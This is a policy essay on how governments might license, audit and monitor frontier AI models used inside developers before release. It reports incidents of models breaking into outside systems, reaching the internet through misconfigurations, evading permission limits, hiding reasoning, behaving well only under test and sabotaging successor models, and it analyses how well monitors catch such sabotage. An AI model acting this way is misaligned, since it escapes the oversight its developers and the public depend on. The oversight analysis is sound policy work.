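*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing approval before training in steps. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, with evidence about expected capabilities, security and plans for testing. Eventually companies might need regulators' approval for particular runs, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A frontier run already requires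 a lot of planning and internal checks, so a review could take place alongside them. This argument is more convincing for one large pre-training run a year than for the constant rounds of reinforcement learning that follow it.

### Limits on AI-led research

By 2026 the proposals had shifted towards what models do inside companies. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors, a process known in the field as recursive self-improvement.

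Anthropic's chief executive went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI's growing role in AI research could outrun people's ability to control it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wanted slower progress but not a halt to training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists five elements for a law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

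Some members of Congress want a stricter rule. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), relying on CNBC's account of Khanna's summary, reports that the agency would also license both training and deployment, and that employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike a licensing rule, a permanent ban would leave no agency able to grant permission.

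In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects AI legislation to have a better chance once Democrats control both chambers of Congress in January. The White House may still be unreceptive, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits that AI developers would agree among themselves. Like a licence, such limits would require safeguards to be in place before further progress, but developers would not need approval from a public authority.

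Banning AI-led research is hard because there is no clear point at which an AI stops helping with research and starts leading it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Anthropic estimated that Claude already led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August. If a ban covered only models working without people, a company might be able to comply by having an engineer approve each change without reading it.

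Lorica finds it more practical to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to help develop its successor, but he asks who would set the criteria and doubts that the company's own judgment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public deployment first, because public use may not show what a model would do with access to a company's training systems.

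Worse, under that waiting period Anthropic could never have used Mythos Preview for research without first releasing it to everyone. The rule would therefore encourage developers to release the models that most need to be held back.

### Reactors and drug trials

Supporters of approval often compare frontier AI with nuclear power and medicine. American law handles the two quite differently.

| | Nuclear reactor | Drug trial |
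|---|---|---|
| What the applicant files | Safety analysis of the design and site, environmental report, emergency plans | Results from animals, manufacturing details, trial plan |
| Who decides | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with advice from an independent committee | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), plus an ethics board |
| Time before work starts | Almost four years for the Vogtle plant in Georgia | 30 days, if the FDA does not object |
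| If the regulator stays silent | Nobody may build | The trial may start, with the ethics board's approval |
| Approval needed if nothing is for sale | Yes | Yes, once people take the drug |

The company behind the Vogtle nuclear plant applied to build and operate two reactors in March 2008, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved them in February 2012. The company still could not load fuel into a reactor until the commission found that the finished reactor met the agreed tests, which it did for the first one in August 2022. In May 2025, an executive order required the commission to decide new applications within 18 months.

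At Anthropic's 2026 pace of about one release every 11 weeks, seven new models would appear during an 18-month review, and the model under review would be obsolete before anyone could use it. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor of a given design will damage its core (the commission's benchmark is once in 10,000 years of operation), but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a model that tries to evade its developer. A reactor's design also stays largely fixed after approval, while a developer may retrain its model every week.

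Nuclear law offers a useful precedent for licensing internal use. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to possess or use a reactor without a licence, so a company needs one even if it keeps all the electricity for itself.

Drug trials are a closer analogy for internal use. The FDA lets a company test a drug on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then often thousands, and can stop the trial at any stage. The company applies to sell the drug only after these trials, and the FDA usually aims to decide within a year. A developer could likewise give a model to ten engineers, then to a department, and then use it to help train its successor.

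Carpenter (2024) defines approval regulation as a government licence that requires a minimum of experiments, and finds that it fits frontier AI poorly in several ways. Regulators would struggle to define the product. The harms are so uncertain that people cannot agree on their probabilities, and the risks may spread from one place to another. Patients in a trial also consent to the danger, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

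Rare failures are a statistical problem too. Anthropic found six intrusions in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. If failures occur independently at that rate, the chance that a trial of 10,000 runs finds none is:

$$\left(1 - \frac{6}{141{,}006}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.65$$

Such a trial would more likely than not have found no failures. Four of the six runs involved the same company, so the real failures were not independent, but this makes a short trial even less reliable.

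*Frontier AI Regulation* points to two less familiar precedents that suit private development better. American builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights, and must fly under restrictions. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, have their staff screened, follow handling rules and accept inspections. Both schemes apply even when there is no product, and the pathogen rules govern how people work with the material without requiring proof that it is harmless.

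### Standards and officials

Regulators need a standard for granting licences, and experts have not agreed on one. The Carnegie Endowment notes wide disagreement about how to identify and measure frontier risks. Smith, who supports licensing, says the science of AI evaluation is very much in its infancy. An official who had to certify a model as safe would have little evidence to base the decision on and could approve or refuse almost any model.

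Supporters can answer that officials should start with conditions that are easier to judge. An inspector can check whether a test environment has internet access, who can copy the weights and whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, considers training security the least controversial of the current proposals. He cites OpenAI's disclosure that in September an internal model used a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, after which the company paused some training. These conditions would make an untrustworthy model less dangerous, though they would not show that a model was trustworthy.

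The shortage of expert officials is harder to fix. Smith warns that machine-learning expertise is concentrated in companies and universities, and *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that regulators who know less than the industry can end up serving it. The number of experts needed depends on what counts as a new model. If ten developers each submitted five models a year, and each review occupied six specialists for a month, the agency would need 25 specialists. If it had to review a new snapshot from each developer every week, it would need 260.

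Governments could hire private testers instead. Lorica is wary of copying credit-rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them. He prefers something like Underwriters Laboratories, a long-established product tester with independent standards. Even private checks meet resistance. Roll Call reports that the industry group NetChoice objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in June's bipartisan draft, which would have required checks only twice a year.

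### Established companies and new ones

Smith fears that complicated rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies. If an application cost $5 million, it would take 0.5% of the yearly budget of a developer spending $1 billion on AI, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. This fixed cost need not entrench large companies, because a spending threshold would exempt the start-up.

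A limit on capability could do more to protect the leaders. If a company already had a model above the limit and the law let it keep using it, competitors would have to ask permission for something the leader already had. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting Amodei shape the rules while Anthropic is winning the race. The objection is a good argument against letting companies set the limits, but a weaker one against a public authority that applies them to existing models as well as new ones.

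A public licence could also solve a coordination problem that companies cannot solve alone. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which no company wants to slow down without assurance that its rivals will too. A legal requirement would bind all domestic developers, so they would not need a private pact of the kind alleged in September's competition lawsuit.

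### Constitutional limits

American courts are suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a license to export encryption source code unlawfully restrained speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules. A developer could argue that model weights are also a form of expression.

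*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring approval for training, for releasing weights and for giving customers access. It concludes that such a scheme could survive even if the First Amendment protects language models, because developers would have procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted some film licensing, provided that censors decided quickly and a court could promptly review their decision. On that reasoning, a 30-day review with an appeal would be much safer legally than one lasting years.

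The free-speech argument is strongest against requiring a licence to publish weights. It is weakest against requiring one for internal use, because a company that lets an agent change its training code is not publishing anything. Arguing that in-house use lies beyond Congress's power over interstate commerce would not help much either. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld federal limits on wheat that a farmer grew for his own farm, because such wheat affected the national market.

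### Moving abroad

A developer could leave a country that required a licence, or fall behind foreign rivals that did not need one. Training is fairly difficult to relocate because large data centres are hard to move. Internal use is easier to relocate, because the developer could run the model abroad while staff used it from their existing desks. A model with 10^12 parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and could be sent abroad in 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

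A licence attached to the place of use would therefore be weak. Congress could instead forbid American companies to use an unlicensed model anywhere. A company would then have to move its headquarters and much of its business to avoid the rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would not perform very large training runs without a cryptographic licence from an authority. The licence could expire, so officials could stop a developer by not renewing it. Such chips would be much better suited to regulating training than internal use, because a chip does much the same calculations whether a customer or one of the developer's researchers is using the model.

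Foreign competition is the more serious objection. Amodei supports slowing down but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes him as arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. The objection is therefore strong against an indefinite ban but much weaker against a review of a few weeks, unless the lead is also only a few weeks long.

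### The incentive to keep models private

A release licence makes selling a model slower and more expensive but doesn't restrict the developer's own use. Suppose a developer tests a model internally for six weeks, then waits 26 weeks for a release licence, and finishes a new model every 11 weeks. When customers get the first model, the company's staff will have two newer ones and will be a week away from a third. The licensing law would have widened the gap between the models available to staff and those available to customers, even if the developer never meant to keep its models secret.

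Some developers might also not apply for a licence at all. Stix and colleagues expected companies to limit releases for competitive advantage, and a slow licensing process would give them another reason to do so. Most companies need revenue, so long delays are more likely than permanent secrecy. A developer with patient investors, like the one in case D, could wait much longer.

Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. As a partial remedy, Smith proposes making a release licence depend on how the company trained the model. A developer that had let an unsafe model build its successor might then be unable to sell the successor. This would discourage the practice in case A, but only for a company that eventually wanted to sell something.

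### A minimal scheme for internal use

A legislature that wanted approval before internal use, with as little delay as possible, could borrow the timetable of drug trials:

1. The law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI or has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue.
2. The developer could test a new model freely in an isolated environment that met minimum security rules.
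3. Before giving the model power to change the code, data or computing used to train other models, it would file a short safety case. Charnock and colleagues suggest four suitable headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.
4. The agency would have 30 days to object, with written reasons and a quick appeal. If it did not object, the developer could go ahead.
5. The developer would file again if the model became much more capable or got wider permissions, and the agency could withdraw its approval after an incident.

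If Anthropic had filed on 24 February, the day staff got Mythos Preview, the model could have started such work on 26 March, 12 days before its announcement. A 30-day delay matters to a company in a close race, but it is much shorter than the wait for reactor approval.

The scheme would cover cases A and D. Case C would need a separate rule for partners. The scheme is weaker in case B, where OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the kind of testing that step 2 allows without approval. The developer needs test results for its safety case, so the law cannot require approval before all testing. It would have to rely on the isolation rules and on inspectors to enforce them.

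Step 3 would also be easy to evade. An engineer could ask the model for new training code and paste it in by hand, without the model ever having permission to change anything. A law that covered code people copy from a model would cover almost everything programmers at these companies do.

Step 5 has no obvious threshold. Kwon and Casper find it unclear, under existing rules, which changes to an internal model should trigger a new assessment. A low threshold would leave the agency with the weekly reviews that would need 260 specialists, while a high one would let a developer make many small improvements without ever filing again. The capability scores would also come largely from the developer's own tests.

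The 30-day default could fail too. If the agency could properly examine only 20 of 50 filings, the other 30 models would go ahead unexamined, and for them licensing would amount to registration. Without the default, those 30 would have to wait, and the law would act as a partial moratorium that nobody had voted for. The 30 days also start only when a developer files, so a company that skipped step 3 could keep using its model until someone found out.

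## How a regulator can learn what an unreleased model does

The argument's last premise is that regulators cannot see what a developer has not released. For example, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for about a month before the US government knew of it, according to Dave Kasten, an AI policy specialist quoted by Hashim in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in current rules that allow this. Many rules don't make clear whether they cover internal use. Most assess a system at fixed moments, but internal systems change constantly. Only the company knows which systems it has and what they do. Earlier sections dealt with the first gap. The other two would remain even if every statute clearly covered internal use.

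### Assessing a system that keeps changing

Customers want a product that stays the same from week to week, so developers sell models in numbered versions. Internally, staff can keep changing a model, or copy it into several variants and develop each separately. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and modifies daily through February. By March it may be far more capable, but the company may have judged each change too small to disclose.

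Suppose each change makes a model 1% better at some dangerous task, and the company reassesses the model only when a single change makes it at least 5% better. After 40 changes, the model is about 49% better and the company has not reassessed it. If the company compared each new version with the last one it assessed, it would have to reassess after the fifth change.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to solving this, since it can require an updated report when a model gets new tools or more computing power at run time. But the provider decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety argument. Kwon and Casper suggest other triggers, such as a new kind of task, a worrying test result or a pattern of incidents. They also consider limiting the total computing power a company can use to run a model before it must assess the model. Officials could verify such a limit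 more easily, but it may track risk badly, because a model that summarises meetings all day would reach it long before one that spends an hour on the riskier work of rewriting training code.

### The circular problem

A regulator normally first establishes that an activity falls within its powers, then demands information, compares the answers with the rules and enforces them. Kwon and Casper argue that with internal systems, officials get stuck at the first step. Whether the law applies depends on facts such as training compute and capabilities, and officials cannot compel a company to reveal these until they know the law applies.

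Their clearest example is the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and even model weights from covered developers, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. A company that never released its model could ignore its duties for years unless an employee reported it.

Officials can more easily find out which companies train frontier models than which models those companies have. Few organisations can afford frontier training, so officials could write to all of them, including Safe Superintelligence. But an official who knows that a company trains frontier models may not know that a particular model exists, and so cannot ask for its test results. A law could address this by requiring developers to list, every quarter and without being asked, each powerful model in internal use and its permissions.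 The state laws do not expressly require such a list. With one, officials would know which models to ask about, but they would still have to check that the list was accurate.

### What companies report about themselves

Registration, which New York and Illinois will require, lets officials know which companies to watch but not which models those companies have. A developer could also avoid registering by undercounting its training compute, and an official without access to its records would have trouble proving the undercount.

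Internal-use reports describe the models more directly, but the state laws require only summaries. A company can mislead without lying by reporting on a typical model instead of its most dangerous one. Kwon and Casper would have companies also report the underlying results and methods.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it fully. Anthropic had also miscounted a survey response. An official with only a summary could hardly have found either problem. Even METR's review had limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, some of which METR had seen through other work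 with the company.

Incident reports are more concrete, but they describe failures, not the ordinary operations that led to them. They also depend on the company noticing a failure, so a developer with poor monitoring has fewer to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups told Senate leaders in September that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

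Anthropic's figures for August show how much happens that is not serious enough to count as an incident. According to *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), about 30,000 agents were working inside the company at any moment. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and automatic monitors blocked roughly 0.002% of them, or about 20,000. A second layer of monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Software and a first review narrow these to about 50, which people then look at.

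A regulator could learn a lot by reading a random sample of the transcripts that otherwise go unread. If 1% of them contained real misbehaviour, a sample of 300 would include at least one such case about 95% of the time. If the share were 0.1%, the chance would fall to about 26%. Sampling is therefore a good way to expose a monitoring system that often misses misbehaviour, but a poor way to find a rare, serious event.

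### Employees

Employees can tell a regulator that a company's reports are wrong, which the company is unlikely to do. Kwon and Casper consider it essential to protect these employees, because insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

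Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. An engineer who maintains the training software and discovers something alarming may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but SB 53 sets so few minimum standards that a dangerous practice may be legal. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, according to Kwon and Casper.

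In September, Senator Chuck Grassley planned to advance the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. As introduced in 2025, the bill would fill part of this gap by also protecting workers who report that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law.

Even well-protected employees will report a problem only if they recognise it, understand that a regulator would care and accept the risk to their careers. A company can make reports less likely by splitting work among small teams, so that nobody sees the whole. Automation has a similar effect, because nobody is watching when an AI agent runs an experiment overnight.

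### Outside auditors

An auditor with access to a company's systems can test what the company reports. The most extensive trial of such access so far ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

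Such access shows that outsiders can examine private models. But the companies took part voluntarily, and a company with something to hide could decline. A company could also give auditors a copy of the model without the permissions the model has in daily use. An auditor who tests only that copy might find it harmless and never learn that staff let the model change training code.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) calls for both evaluators and examiners. Evaluators test models and may find that one has crossed a danger level without the company responding. Examiners review the company's practices and may find that it never ran the tests it promised. The blueprint also separates checking whether a developer follows its framework from judging whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors could eventually help check compliance, but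 the government would always remain responsible for judging the framework.

Independence is also a practical problem. METR acknowledges that the companies it has assessed also provide it with access and tokens. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits paid for by OpenAI. A company that funds an investigation can decide how extensive it will be. The funding does not show that METR went easy on OpenAI, and METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that it is willing to embarrass a partner.

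Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the auditors. It would also rotate audit teams and cap the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one developer. In the final stage of its plan, each developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If the two reached very different conclusions, officials would investigate.

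Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationally. Stan also reports that California has passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that dozens of countries want mandatory audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues advise California to build up the organisations that can evaluate models, and to decide early how to sort incident reports and how detailed frameworks should be. SB 53 currently requires companies to disclose their evidence, but Kwon and Casper find that the Act provides no independent way to verify it.

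### Resident inspectors

A company has time to prepare for an auditor who visits once a year. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work on site at American nuclear plants and can see monitoring data in real time. The Federal Reserve keeps standing teams to supervise the largest banks, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a similar team for frontier developers. California lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside these companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

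Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators voluntarily, and they would do a similar job. They would come from several organisations and have access comparable to the company's own risk teams'. They would verify safety practices and report incidents.

Resident inspectors are the best source of information about a system that changes constantly. They see normal operations, so they can notice departures from them. In case A, an inspector could see, on the day it happened, that an unreleased model had gained permission to edit its successor's training code. But inspectors see only the systems they know about, and a company could keep a sensitive project on a separate network or discuss it only in person. Inspectors who work with the same people for years may also start to see things the company's way, which is a good reason to rotate them.

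### Chips and data centres

A regulator can also look at the hardware. Chip sellers know who bought their processors, and cloud companies know who rents them. These records come from other companies and do not depend on the developer's honesty, unless the developer makes its own chips and runs its own data centres, as Google does. A large data centre is also hard to hide. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a facility with 100,000 chips draws about 140 megawatts.

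Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to report the location and computing power of clusters theoretically able to perform 10^20 operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Officials can use hardware records to calculate the most training a company could have done. In the earlier example, a facility with 100,000 chips takes about 29 days to reach the American threshold, so it could complete three such training runs in 90 days, while a company with 10,000 of the same chips could not complete one. Officials could therefore rule out some secret training runs, and question a company that reported no large model but had the capacity to train several.

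A regulator could not tell from these records what the chips were doing. Much of reinforcement learning consists of a model generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies or rent chips abroad. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with the developer's records. That would help verify training but not internal use, where a model with access to the right code can do serious damage with very little computing power.

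### The IAPS reporting standard

Officials will depend on company reports for much of what they know about unreleased models. In April the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a reporting standard meant to satisfy the laws of California, New York and the EU together. Delaney and colleagues base it on two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals a model. For each threat, the developer considers whether the model or person has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

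| | A model that misbehaves | An insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Research and coding ability; ability to hide its reasoning | How much the model adds to public tools for making weapons or hacking |
| Motive | Behaviour when it seems unwatched; cheating on tasks | Background checks; past security violations |
| Opportunity | Permissions, monitoring, and tests in which a model tries to defeat the controls | Number of people with access; logs; approval rules |

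A developer can argue that its model is safe because it lacks the means, the motive or the opportunity to cause harm, but Delaney and colleagues want evidence on all three. They expect that arguments about means will weaken as models improve. Arguments about opportunity may also fail once a model is better at hacking than the people who built its restrictions. In the long run, developers may have to rely mostly on evidence that a model does not want to cause harm, which is the hardest kind to obtain.

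The standard applies to any internal system that is riskier than anything the developer has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If any of the three factors gets worse, the developer has 14 days to update its safety case. It also files a report every quarter, in case many small changes have added up. For Mythos Preview, the first report would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic announced the model.

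Developers would also have to give the best counterarguments to their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. Details about insider threats would go into a confidential annex because a thief could use them. Delaney and colleagues also advise companies to consider, when redacting the report, that a misbehaving AI system might read it.

The standard has two weaknesses. The test is whether a model adds meaningfully to the risk from systems already public, so the acceptable level of risk can rise a little with every release. The standard also leaves out ordinary mistakes. If a model accidentally writes a bug that weakens its successor's safety training, the report has no obvious place to describe it.

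### A sample report for case A

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model, Model 7, to help build Model 8. A short report on the first threat might contain the following entries (the figures are invented).

| Entry | What the developer writes | Who outside the company could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Model 7 is more capable than anything we sell | An auditor with access to the model |
| Means: research | It solves 62% of engineering tasks taken from our own code | An auditor who can rerun the tasks |
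| Means: public tests | It has these scores on three public benchmarks | Anyone, after release, if the released version is the same |
| Motive: tests | It misbehaved in 3 of 2,000 tests in which it seemed unwatched | An auditor, but the model may recognise the tests |
| Motive: daily use | It tried 14 times to get around a limit on its permissions | An auditor or inspector with the original logs |
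| Opportunity: permissions | It can edit Model 8's training code but not its own access rights | An inspector, by trying it |
| Opportunity: review | No person reads 20% of its code changes | An auditor with the code's version history |
| Opportunity: monitoring | Our monitor catches 88% of planted sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of harmless changes | An auditor who plants different sabotage |
| Counterargument | Model 7 may behave well only when it suspects a test | Anyone can judge the reasoning, but not the evidence |

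Before release, members of the public and officials who received only the report could check almost none of this. An auditor with access to the company's systems could verify the entries on opportunity most easily, because they concern logs and settings. Even a good auditor would remain unsure about the entries on motive.

Some of the figures are also less reassuring than they look. If Model 7 makes 40,000 code changes in a quarter, 8,000 go in unread. The monitor wrongly flags about 400. If five changes were real sabotage, it would catch about four, and staff would have to recognise those four among the 400 false alarms. An outsider also couldn't tell from even a perfectly accurate report whether Model 7 had already damaged Model 8. Someone would have to examine Model 8 and its training data to find out.

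### Disclosing how AI builds AI

Much of what outsiders know about automated AI research comes from patchy voluntary disclosures, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that the early transparency laws do not target this research. The October proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would make disclosure compulsory. DiMolfetta reports that the proposal came while a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

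Under the group's August blueprint, developers would file confidential reports every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a major change in how much of their research is done by AI. The blueprint bases this timetable on the one listed companies follow when they report to the US securities regulator. The requirement would apply to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. There is no revenue test, so it would cover a well-funded developer that sells nothing (case D).

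The main figures would be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as researcher hours saved, would only supplement them. Checkable figures are an improvement on Anthropic's figure of 26% for AI-led research, because the line between AI that collaborates and AI that leads is partly subjective, as the company admits. But the share of computing power can also mislead, because an agent might use almost none to choose an experiment that then runs for a week on thousands of chips.

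The blueprint therefore also includes a test of whether people really supervise the work. One condition is that they have time to assess each action. Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August. If 1,000 people each checked one decision a minute for a 160-hour working month, they would get through 9.6 million, or less than 1%. Anthropic would fail the test unless regulators defined an action as something much larger, such as a finished code change.

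Proposals differ on who should see the results. The blueprint would keep most filings confidential and publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favors public disclosure and would reserve only particularly sensitive information for the government. METR's criticism of Anthropic's report is a good argument for publishing more, because outside experts can find mistakes that a small government office might miss.

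### Secrets, false assurance and staff

Each additional person who can inspect a model increases the risk of a leak. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, officials could demand a model's weights, and a government store holding copies from every developer would be an exceptional target for foreign spies. Auditors can avoid most of this danger by working on the company's own computers. Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an examiner may have to understand a new training method to judge its risks and will still know it after changing jobs. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that secure arrangements are complex to set up, but note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle comparable secrets.

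False assurance may be the greater problem. A company could cite a clean audit as proof that its model is safe, even if the auditor checked only whether the company had followed its own undemanding framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers get no legal immunity for passing an examination, and that private auditors be liable for negligence once the public depends mainly on their work.

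The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that neither the methods for measuring self-improving AI nor the institutions to apply them exist yet. Computing alone would cost $16 million a year if officials examined ten developers four times a year and each examination used as many tokens as METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. A federal agency could afford that, and it is small compared with what developers spend. Finding skilled examiners would be harder, as it would be for a licensing agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks the government can maintain enough expertise but probably not enough people to examine every developer continuously. Delaney and colleagues warn that their reports are only as useful as the regulator's ability to assess them.
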